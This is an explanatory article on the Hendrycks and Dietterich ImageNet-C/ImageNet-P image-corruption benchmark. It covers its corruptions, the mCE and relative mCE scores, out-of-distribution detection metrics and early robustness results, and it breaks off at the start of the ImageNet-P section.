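# The Hendrycks and Dietterich benchmark for image corruptions, and its use in out-of-distribution evaluation

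## What the benchmark tests, and how that differs from detecting unusual inputs

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are collections of images for testing image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a photograph. Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University published them in 2019. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary photographs degraded by fixed algorithms that add noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion, and a classifier does well if it still names the object correctly. ImageNet-P consists of sequences of images that change very little from frame to frame, and a classifier does well if its answer stays the same throughout a sequence.

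Later papers have also used the corrupted images to study out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means identifying inputs that are unlike a system's training data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) contains no OOD detection experiment in its main text or appendices.

### ImageNet and the assumption behind its scores

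Both collections start from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The usual version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images held out for testing. The classes are narrow, and over a hundred are dog breeds. The standard score is top-1 error, the share of images on which the classifier's first choice is wrong. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, has a top-1 error of 43.5%, and ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, has 23.9%. Some papers instead report top-5 accuracy, where an answer is right if the true class is among the classifier's first five choices.

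Validation accuracy predicts performance in use only if the images met in use resemble the training images. The formal assumption is that all images are "independent and identically distributed", meaning that each one, in training and in testing, is a separate draw from the same distribution. Validation images satisfy this almost by construction, since they come from the same source as the training images. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) pointed out that ImageNet's photographs come from the sharing site Flickr, where people tend to upload their best shots. A good validation score therefore describes, at most, accuracy on other good photographs.

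### Two ways for an image to be unusual

Suppose you give an ImageNet classifier a badly out-of-focus photograph of a golden retriever and a sharp photograph of a giraffe. "Golden retriever" is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but "giraffe" is not.

The blurred retriever is a case of covariate shift because the image looks different from the training images but its correct label is still among the training classes. The classifier could therefore still label it correctly. The giraffe is a case of semantic shift because its class was not among the training classes. The classifier must always return one of its 1,000 labels, so it cannot label the giraffe correctly.

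Researchers apply the term "out-of-distribution" to both photographs, which causes a good deal of confusion. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a suite of tests for detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Vasiljevic and colleagues had earlier called blurred photographs out-of-distribution inputs, and *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still applies "OOD" to distorted pictures of familiar categories. The term is clear as long as a paper names the training set and states how the new images differ from it.

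### Three questions about the same system

Robustness concerns only whether the classifier still returns the correct label. OOD detection concerns whether the system flags images that are foreign to its training data, and failure detection concerns whether it flags images that the classifier gets wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), limits failure detection to mistakes on in-distribution data. A broader definition, which suits corrupted images better, covers any wrong answer, whatever its cause.

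The two photographs give different verdicts under each question. The OOD column below assumes a detector whose job is to find new classes.

| Image and answer | Robustness | OOD detection (new classes) | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred golden retriever, labelled "golden retriever" | Success | Should accept | Should accept |
| Blurred golden retriever, labelled "Labrador" | Error | Should accept | Should flag |
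| Sharp giraffe, given any label | Not tested | Should flag | Should flag |

A detector of new classes should accept the misclassified retriever, even though the label is wrong and a user would want to know. A detector of degraded images should flag both retrievers, including the one the classifier labelled correctly. Researchers have used both designs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, named realistic distortion of inputs as one way to produce OOD test examples. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, include a "full-spectrum" test in which a detector must accept distorted images of known classes.

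The Hendrycks and Dietterich benchmark tests only robustness. In their introduction, they set aside research on "unknown unknowns", citing Hendrycks's own detection papers, and focused on what they called two other forms of robustness. Their scores use the classifier's labels and their ranking, not its probabilities, so they don't measure how confident the classifier was in its wrong answers.

### How a detector works and how researchers score it

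A detector assigns each image a number and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score comes straight from the classifier. The network's last layer produces one raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The system accepts an image if its MSP reaches the threshold and flags it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP as a baseline for both OOD detection and failure detection, which they treated as related problems. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to beat.

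In an invented example of the scoring, a test contains 20 photographs of known classes and 4 of new animals. The MSP is above 0.90 for 18 of the known-class photographs, and 0.60 and 0.40 for the other two. For the new animals, it is 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30.

The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one known photograph and one new animal, in which the known photograph has the higher MSP. The twenty known photographs and four new animals make 80 pairs. Eighteen known photographs have a higher MSP than the animal at 0.85, eighteen than the one at 0.70, nineteen than the one at 0.50, and all twenty than the one at 0.30. That is 75 pairs out of 80, so the AUROC is about 94%. A detector that scores images at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets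 100%.

The other common measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95), is stricter and uses a single threshold. Here, a threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 known photographs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the four new animals, so the FPR@95 is 50%, although the same scores gave an AUROC of 94%.

This calculation treats known images as the "positives", as Lu and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD images as the positives. Under their convention, the system must catch all four animals to catch at least 95% of them, so it has to flag every image scoring 0.85 or below. Two of the 20 known photographs fall in that range, so the FPR@95 becomes 10%. The AUROC is the same under either convention, but an FPR@95 is hard to interpret unless the convention is stated.

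The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can rank images well and still be a poor measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their classifier's wrong answers had an average MSP of 80%. Right answers usually had a higher MSP, so it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. The MSP also separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

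Blur also changes the probabilities a network assigns to each class. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one class takes nearly all the probability and high when many classes share it. For VGG-16, another standard ImageNet network, the average entropy rose from 1.18 on sharp images to 3.80 on heavily defocused ones. After further training on a mix of sharp and defocused images, the network's top-5 accuracy under heavy blur rose from 61% to 87%, and its average entropy under that blur fell to 1.66. The training that improved accuracy had also removed most of the signal that a detector might have used to identify the blur. Improving robustness can therefore make this kind of detection harder, which is one good reason to keep the two scores separate.

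### Average case and worst case

Before 2019 "robustness" in image recognition often meant resistance to adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly in order to cause a mistake. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness by contrast with it. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, $D$ the distribution of ordinary labelled images, and $C$ a set of corruptions. Corruption robustness is

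$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is the classifier's accuracy on images drawn from $D$ and altered by a corruption $c$, averaged over corruptions. In principle, the average weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Nobody has measured those frequencies, and the benchmark's main score, mean Corruption Error, weights its 15 corruptions equally.

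Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern added to the pixels, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ is a small limit on that size. The formula gives the classifier's accuracy under the most damaging pattern within the limit. As written, it uses a single $\delta$ for all images, whereas an attacker usually computes a new one for each image, which lowers accuracy further.

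The search for $\delta$ depends on the classifier under attack, so two classifiers are tested on different altered images. Corruptions such as fog do not depend on the classifier, so Hendrycks and Dietterich could generate the images once and let everyone test on the same files. However, a good average on these images is only weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, because a classifier may withstand snow, fog and compression and still fail on a pattern too faint for a person to see.

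### What earlier studies had found

Several groups had already measured how much accuracy falls on degraded images, each using its own distortions, networks and image sets. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) had people sort pictures into 16 everyday categories after seeing each for a fifth of a second, and gave three pretrained networks the same task. With a modest amount of random noise, accuracy dropped from 90% to 44% for VGG-16 and from 70% to 19% for AlexNet, but only from 81% to 75% for people. Under stronger noise, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the images, whatever they showed.

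An obvious remedy is to train on distorted images. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested this using photographs of ten dog breeds. They fine-tuned networks (trained already-trained networks further) on noisy or blurred photographs and compared them with volunteers recruited online. The networks improved, but people still did much better, even on the distortion that a network had been trained on.

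In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, the same two researchers, Dodge and Karam (2017), tested whether tuning a network on one distortion helps it with another. They chose noise and blur because noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it. They summarised accuracy across all strengths of a distortion in one number between 0 and 1. On Caltech101, a set of images of common objects, a network tuned on clean images scored 0.58 under noise. Tuning on noise raised this to 0.79, while tuning on blur left it at 0.58. Under blur, the clean network scored 0.35, the noise-tuned one 0.40 and the blur-tuned one 0.71. A single network tuned on both distortions scored 0.80 under noise and 0.68 under blur, so accuracy was low mainly for distortions missing from the training.

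Hendrycks and Dietterich credited a 2017 study by Geirhos and colleagues with a similar finding, that tuning on specific corruptions does not generalise. That study tested only networks that were already trained and left the effect of training on noise to future work. The evidence is in the 2018 sequel, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues. They trained networks from scratch on distorted images and found that the networks beat people on the exact distortion used in training. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (scattered pixels turned black or white) performed at chance level on uniform noise (every pixel shifted by a random amount), even though the two look much alike to people.

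Vasiljevic and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur can partly carry over to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cited this work in 2019 as showing that tuning on one type is not enough for the others, which understates the transfer. Tuning VGG-16 on several strengths of defocus blur raised its top-5 accuracy on images blurred by camera shake from 69% to 81%, but lowered it on horizontal motion blur from 83% to 81%. Tuning on camera shake improved accuracy on both of the other types. How far the training carries over seems to depend on how much two distortions have in common, which is difficult to judge by eye.

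These results suggest that training on a distortion makes a model robust to that distortion but often to little else. A benchmark of known distortions therefore measures general robustness only if the models tested were not trained on them. In a July 2018 draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich prohibited such training. The final paper discourages it and asks researchers to disclose it.

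The draft already contained ImageNet-C, but instead of ImageNet-P it had Icons-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes collected from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. One test held back every Microsoft icon during training. A ResNet then recognised 58% of them, compared with 97% when the held-back icons were other versions of familiar ones. Another test held back subtypes, such as the ducks within the class "bird", and accuracy was again around 60%. The final paper leaves out Icons-50, though an appendix still has a subtype test on photographs. Subtype tests are hard to classify as covariate or semantic shift, because the answer depends on the classifier's classes. An unfamiliar duck is a covariate shift if "bird" is a class, but a semantic shift if the classes are individual species.

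## How ImageNet-C is built and scored, and what it first showed

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption algorithms to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each algorithm has five strengths, which they call severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions and the full set holds 3.75 million images. Each corrupted image keeps the label of the original photograph.

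### The fifteen corruptions

The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. The table gives the weakest and strongest settings for full-size images (224 × 224 pixels). The settings come from YAMLE, a software library whose developers adapted the original code and rewrote its motion blur. Colour values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

| Group | Corruption | What the algorithm does | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
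|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Adds a random amount to every colour value | Standard deviation 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Replaces each value with a simulated photon count | 60 photons at full brightness | 3 photons |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Sets scattered values to 0 or 1 | 3% of values | 27% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | Spreads each pixel over a disc | Radius 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
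| Blur | Frosted glass blur | Blurs slightly, swaps nearby pixels, blurs again | Swaps up to 1 pixel away | 4 pixels |
| Blur | Motion blur | Smears the image along a line | Spread of 3 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Blur | Zoom blur | Averages the image with enlarged copies | Up to about 10% larger | 30% |
| Weather | Snow | Adds white streaks and blends in a whitened copy | 20% whitened copy | 45% |
| Weather | Frost | Dims the image and adds a photograph of ice | Image × 1, ice × 0.4 | Image × 0.6, ice × 0.75 |
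| Weather | Fog | Adds a random cloud | Cloud strength 1.5 | 3 |
| Weather | Brightness | Makes every pixel brighter | Adds 0.1 | Adds 0.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Pulls every pixel towards the image's average | Keeps 40% of the difference | 5% |
| Digital | Elastic transform | Stretches and shifts parts of the image | Moves anchor points up to 10% of the width | 2% |
| Digital | Pixelate | Shrinks the image and enlarges it again | To 60% of its width | 25% |
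| Digital | JPEG compression | Saves the image at low quality | Quality 25 | Quality 7 |

The three kinds of noise affect different parts of a picture. Gaussian noise has the same spread everywhere, and at severity 5 its standard deviation is about 97 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Shot noise imitates a sensor counting photons in poor light. If a colour value is $x$ and full brightness corresponds to $c$ photons, the algorithm draws a random count with average $cx$ and divides it by $c$. The result has an average of $x$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/c}$, so black areas stay clean and bright areas turn grainy. Impulse noise leaves most values unchanged and sets the rest to the minimum or maximum. It changes red, green and blue values separately, which produces coloured dots.

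Fog shows how a weather effect can come from a short formula. The algorithm first makes a cloud by filling a grid with random heights, coarsely at first and then in finer and finer steps. Let $x$ be a colour value in the photograph, $M$ the largest value in the photograph, $F$ the cloud's value at that pixel (between 0 and 1) and $a$ the cloud's strength. The new value is

$$x' = (x + aF)\,\frac{M}{M+a}$$

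If $M = 1$, the difference between any two pixels of the photograph shrinks to $1/(1+a)$ of its original size. The photograph therefore keeps 40% of its contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5, and the cloud is added to it.

Real fog also varies at a given thickness, so Hendrycks and Dietterich randomized the corruptions where they could, and no two images get the same fog pattern. Frost varies less, because the algorithm takes a random patch from one of a few photographs of ice crystals. YAMLE's code lists six of these photographs but selects only from the first five.

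### Extra corruptions, small images and file compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four validation corruptions, one for each group, so that researchers could tune a method without looking at the test corruptions. Speckle noise resembles shot noise, but its spread grows in proportion to brightness. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Spatter covers parts of the image with water at severities 1 to 3 and with mud at severities 4 and 5. Saturate reduces colour saturation at severities 1 and 2 and increases it at severities 3 to 5.

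Smaller versions of the benchmark allow quicker experiments. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C use images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 classes at 64 by 64. A given severity is much milder on small images. In YAMLE's code, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a 32-pixel image, which is between severities 1 and 2 at full size. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in their 2018 draft that results on 32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones. Their final paper offers CIFAR-10-C without this warning, but it is still risky to assume that a result on CIFAR-10-C carries over to ImageNet-C.

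Every ImageNet-C image is saved as a lightly compressed JPEG, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage, and an image from the JPEG category has been compressed twice. Researchers can avoid this by applying the corruptions in memory, but this changes the scores. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the released files were significantly harder than the same corruptions without the extra compression. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two versions as separate tests.

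Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend, in the notes to their code, testing on the released files so that everyone uses identical images. The choice of images also affects the main score, which divides a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. If a researcher measures errors on the easier in-memory images and divides by AlexNet's published errors on the released files, the classifier will look better than it is.

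### Rules for training and testing

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions that are new to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people do this well and have no trouble with a new Instagram filter, for example. Researchers should therefore leave the 15 test corruptions out of training, or state that they trained on them. They may otherwise train on ImageNet and any other images, and may use standard augmentation such as cropping and mirroring.

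Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. The boundary is unclear, though, because uniform noise differs from the benchmark's Gaussian noise only in how the sizes of its random shifts are distributed. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) studies training on random pixel noise, so it reports one score with the noise corruptions and another without them.

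Some later papers also don't clearly separate the test corruptions from the validation corruptions. *SwordBench* (2026) and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) both describe ImageNet-C as a set of 19 corruptions, whereas *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) keeps to the 15 test corruptions. An average over 19 is not comparable with the published scores, and a researcher who tests on all 19 has no corruption left for tuning. Even a score over 15 corruptions may not cover the standard test set. The noise-free score in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers* covers the 15 that remain after removing the four kinds of noise from the full 19.

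### Mean Corruption Error

The main score starts from the top-1 error $E_{s,c}^{f}$ of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Brightness rarely hides an object and fog often does, so the raw errors for different corruptions are on different levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{E_{1,c}^{f} + E_{2,c}^{f} + \cdots + E_{5,c}^{f}}{E_{1,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} + E_{2,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} + \cdots + E_{5,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

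This is the Corruption Error, usually given as a percentage. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

ResNet-50 has a Corruption Error of 80 on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's error on this corruption, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6%, so ResNet-50 misclassifies 0.80 × 88.6%, or about 70.9%, of the noisy images.

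The highest possible mCE is about 129, which a classifier would get by misclassifying every corrupted image. That is not far above AlexNet's score of 100, because AlexNet itself misclassifies most of the images.

Researchers don't have to run AlexNet themselves, because Hendrycks and Dietterich published its average error for each corruption. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives the same figures to six decimal places.

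### Relative mCE

A classifier can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate in general. Suppose that two classifiers both lose 30 points of accuracy when fog appears, but one of them started with fewer errors on clean images. It will have the lower Corruption Error, although fog did both the same harm. Relative mCE removes the head start by subtracting each network's clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

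Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% on clean images to 70.9%, an increase of 47.0 points. It raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points. ResNet-50's relative Corruption Error is the ratio of these increases, 47.0/45.1, or 104%. A value above 100% means that noise raises ResNet-50's error more than AlexNet's, although ResNet-50 still makes fewer mistakes on noisy images.

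The paper prints this formula without the brackets. Read literally, it subtracts the clean error once from the sum of five errors, which would give ResNet-50 a relative score of about 83 on Gaussian noise. The published value is 104, so the clean error must be subtracted at every severity.

The two scores differ much more on JPEG compression. AlexNet's average error is 60.7% and ResNet-50's Corruption Error is 77, which puts ResNet-50's average error at about 46.7%. Compression therefore adds about 22.8 points to ResNet-50's error and 17.2 to AlexNet's. The ratio of these rounded increases is about 133%, and the published relative score is 132. JPEG compression looks like one of ResNet-50's better results on the ordinary score, but it is the second worst on the relative score, after the elastic transform.

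### How much each corruption counts

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet, even an imaginary one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE becomes the plain average error. The choice matters more than their remark suggests, because AlexNet's error on each corruption determines how much a percentage point of error there adds to mCE. The last two columns below show how each score changes when a classifier's error rate on one corruption rises by ten percentage points.

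| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | Corruption Error | Relative Corruption Error | Ten points add to Corruption Error | Ten points add to relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 76.6% | 83 | 107 | 11 | 20 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% | 80 | 104 | 11 | 22 |
| Elastic transform | 64.6% | 54.9% | 85 | 146 | 15 | 47 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 46.7% | 77 | 132 | 16 | 58 |
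| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.2% | 57 | 62 | 18 | 77 |

Reducing a classifier's error by ten percentage points lowers mCE by about 1.2 points if the improvement is on brightness but only 0.7 if it is on impulse noise, even though average error falls by the same amount. mCE therefore weights improvements most heavily on the corruptions that AlexNet handled best, and nobody has argued that those matter most.

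The relative score exaggerates this effect because the denominator is very small for a corruption that hardly hurt AlexNet. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, has a relative mCE of 117.9. Nearly half of the excess over 100 comes from JPEG compression, where its relative score is 229.

Relative mCE also needs to be read alongside the clean error. A program that gave every image the same label would have a clean error of 99.9%, but no corruption could raise that error, so its relative mCE would be a perfect score of zero.

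mCE also leaves out the real-world frequencies that the definition of corruption robustness calls for. Snow counts as much as JPEG compression, and severity 5 counts as much as severity 1. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but they make mCE a poor guide for any particular use. Someone choosing a classifier for an indoor camera would do better to ignore the average and look at the scores for noise and blur, which the paper lists separately.

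Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that anyone who proposes a metric state how it differs from the property it is meant to measure. They use Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 paper as a case study and object that it doesn't discuss how to act on the results. The objection is fair when it comes to choosing between models. But Hendrycks and Dietterich did tell readers to keep test data out of training. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues have a category in their survey for papers that make this recommendation, yet they list the 2019 paper as making no recommendations.

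Later researchers have changed the score in several ways. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error next to mCE, which takes no extra work and shows whether the weighting matters. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) drops the division by AlexNet's errors because it tests vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which are built very differently from AlexNet. That reason is weak, because AlexNet's errors only set the weights, which are the same for every network tested. The same study uses only severities 2 and 5, and it notes that its scores are not comparable with published ones.

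### Whether the severities and groups mean what they suggest

A severity of 3 means only that a setting is the third of five. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), Becker, Weiss and colleagues measured how much damage each setting does. They applied the ImageNet-C algorithms, including the validation corruptions, to photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes used to test object detectors. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the damaged image with the original pixel by pixel, in decibels. A lower value means more damage.

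The steps between severities were uneven, and some were reversed. The elastic transform measured 14.4 and 12.8 decibels at severities 1 and 2, but between 18 and 19 at severities 3 to 5, so the two lowest severities changed the pixels most. This is because YAMLE's code moves the anchor points of the image by up to 10% and 20% of its width at severities 1 and 2, but by only 2% at the higher severities, where it also adds fine ripples.

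Corruptions that damage pixels more are not always harder to classify, however. At severity 5, brightness measured 9.4 decibels, which is worse than Gaussian noise at 10.6, yet AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness than on any other corruption. Becker and colleagues present these measurements as descriptions of the images, not as predictions of how a model will do. For comparing corruptions, dividing by a real classifier's errors is probably the better adjustment, even though it weights them oddly.

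Model accuracy also doesn't always fall as severity rises. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, at three severities. Glass blur lowered accuracy most at the low severity and least at the high one. In the ImageNet-C code, glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels in two rounds at severity 1, but swaps pixels over a longer distance in a single round at severity 2, so it isn't obvious which should be harder.

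mCE is unaffected by any of this, because it adds up all five severities whatever their order. The trouble arises when a paper reports only some of them, or plots accuracy against severity as if the steps were equal.

A more basic problem is that the original label may no longer be correct at severity 5. If snow or noise has wiped out the object, the image has no right answer, but it is still scored against the original label. Ford and colleagues note that work on random corruptions commonly assumes the label still holds. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not check how many images remain recognisable, so the lowest mCE that any classifier could reach is unknown.

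Becker and colleagues also argue that the four groups reflect the benchmark's design rather than how images form. They classify each corruption both by its visible effect and by its origin, which can be the scene, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing, or transmission. Noise and blur are separate groups in ImageNet-C, but both arise mainly in the lens and sensor. The "digital" group splits into contrast, compression, resolution and geometry, and brightness is reclassified from "weather" to exposure.

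Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that brightness varies with daylight and that contrast depends partly on lighting conditions, but they classed brightness as a weather corruption and contrast as a digital one.

Regrouping the corruptions would change claims about groups but not a classifier's mCE, which averages the 15 corruptions directly. A classifier may have a good "weather" average because of brightness, on which ResNet-50 has a Corruption Error of 57, compared with 78 on snow. Performance can also differ between similar-looking effects. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that handles Gaussian blur may still fail on blur caused by movement.

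### What the first tests found

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet images. The table puts the main results together.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
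| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, so the newer network made fewer mistakes on corrupted images. But relative mCE rose slightly, from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress came from better overall accuracy and that robustness in itself had "barely changed".

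Plain error rates show the same pattern. The published figures imply that corruption raises AlexNet's error by about 35 points, from 43.5% to about 79%, and ResNet-50's by about 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%.

A caption in the paper even suggests that robustness declined from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the evidence for this is weak. Most of the rise in relative mCE comes from two corruptions, elastic transform and JPEG compression, whose scores are divided by small AlexNet figures. Without these two corruptions, ResNet-50's relative mCE would be almost exactly 100.

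The DenseNets and ResNeXts are exceptions to this standstill. A DenseNet passes the output of each layer to many later layers, and a ResNeXt runs many parallel branches within each layer. ResNeXt-50's clean error is only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images and still has the lower mCE. The larger versions have even lower mCEs, and their relative mCEs of 84.6 and 80.1 mean that their error rose less under corruption than AlexNet's did. Hendrycks and Dietterich took this as a sign that corruption robustness may be a better measure of progress than clean accuracy.

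Small differences in the table deserve some caution, because the mCE of the same design can evidently differ by about four points from one research group to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, but in the notes to their code they mention another group whose ResNet-50 had 80.6 before any improvement. The gap between ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 is twice the size of that difference, unlike the gap between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

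### Attempts to make networks more robust

One simple measure that helped was histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values in an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a version that works on small regions and limits how much it can raise the contrast. They processed the images this way and trained an existing ResNet-50 on them for five more passes through the data. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, and its clean error fell slightly, from 23.87% to 23.55%. Error fell a little on most corruptions, which is more encouraging than a large gain on one.

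Multiscale networks, which process coarse and fine versions of an image side by side, brought a similar gain. A Multigrid network reached an mCE of 73.3 and a Multi-Scale Dense Network 73.6, although both had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50. The Multigrid network did especially well on noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that a network with a view of the whole object can more easily ignore stray pixels, but they did not test this.

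The largest gain for ResNet-50 came from changing its training images. Geirhos and colleagues had made Stylized ImageNet by repainting ImageNet photographs in other visual styles, which changes the textures but keeps the shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylized images had an mCE of 69.3, but its clean error rose by about 1.5 points to 25.4%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried removing noise from images before classifying them, but this made overall performance worse. They used non-local means, a method that averages patches of an image that look alike, and set its strength by estimating how noisy each image was. The mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attributed the increase to the method also smoothing away fine detail in images that had no noise, so that the losses on other corruptions outweighed the gains on noise. The method would have appeared to help if they had tested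 it only on noisy images.

Stability training, which teaches a network to give nearly the same probabilities for a clean image and a noisy copy of it, also failed. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried three noise strengths and three weights for the extra training goal, and every combination raised ResNet-50's mCE. Although the training used uniform noise, it did not help even with the noise corruptions in the test. This fits the earlier finding by Geirhos and colleagues that a network trained on one kind of noise can still perform poorly on another.

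Averaging a network's predictions over ten crops of an image improved accuracy, but mCE improved no more than the gain in accuracy would explain. The method also requires running the network ten times for each image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked whether smaller networks are more robust, on the theory that simpler models generalise better. They tested CondenseNets, which save space by removing connections. One had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8, and a smaller one had 28.9% and 84.6. They concluded that small models are less robust than larger ones of similar accuracy, but their results support a narrower claim, that enlarging a DenseNet or a ResNeXt makes it more robust. The CondenseNets were less robust than DenseNet-121, but VGG-19 with batch normalisation, a far larger network with almost the same clean error as the first CondenseNet, had a slightly worse mCE of 81.6.

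### The comparison with people

Hendrycks and Dietterich ended their comparison of network designs by calling supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman". In the 2018 draft, they reason that relative robustness remains near AlexNet's level "and therefore below human-level". Neither version includes a trial with people, and a comparison with AlexNet doesn't show how the classifiers compare with humans.

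The claim was still plausible, because people had outperformed networks on noisy and blurred images in earlier trials. But those trials used only a few distortions and few categories, and few people could name all of ImageNet's dog breeds even in sharp photographs. Without human results on the same images, nobody could say how many of ResNet-50's errors a person would have avoided, especially at severity 5.

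## ImageNet-P: how often small changes alter the answer

ImageNet-P tests whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer while a photograph changes in small steps. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this perturbation robustness and define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)\big)\right]$$

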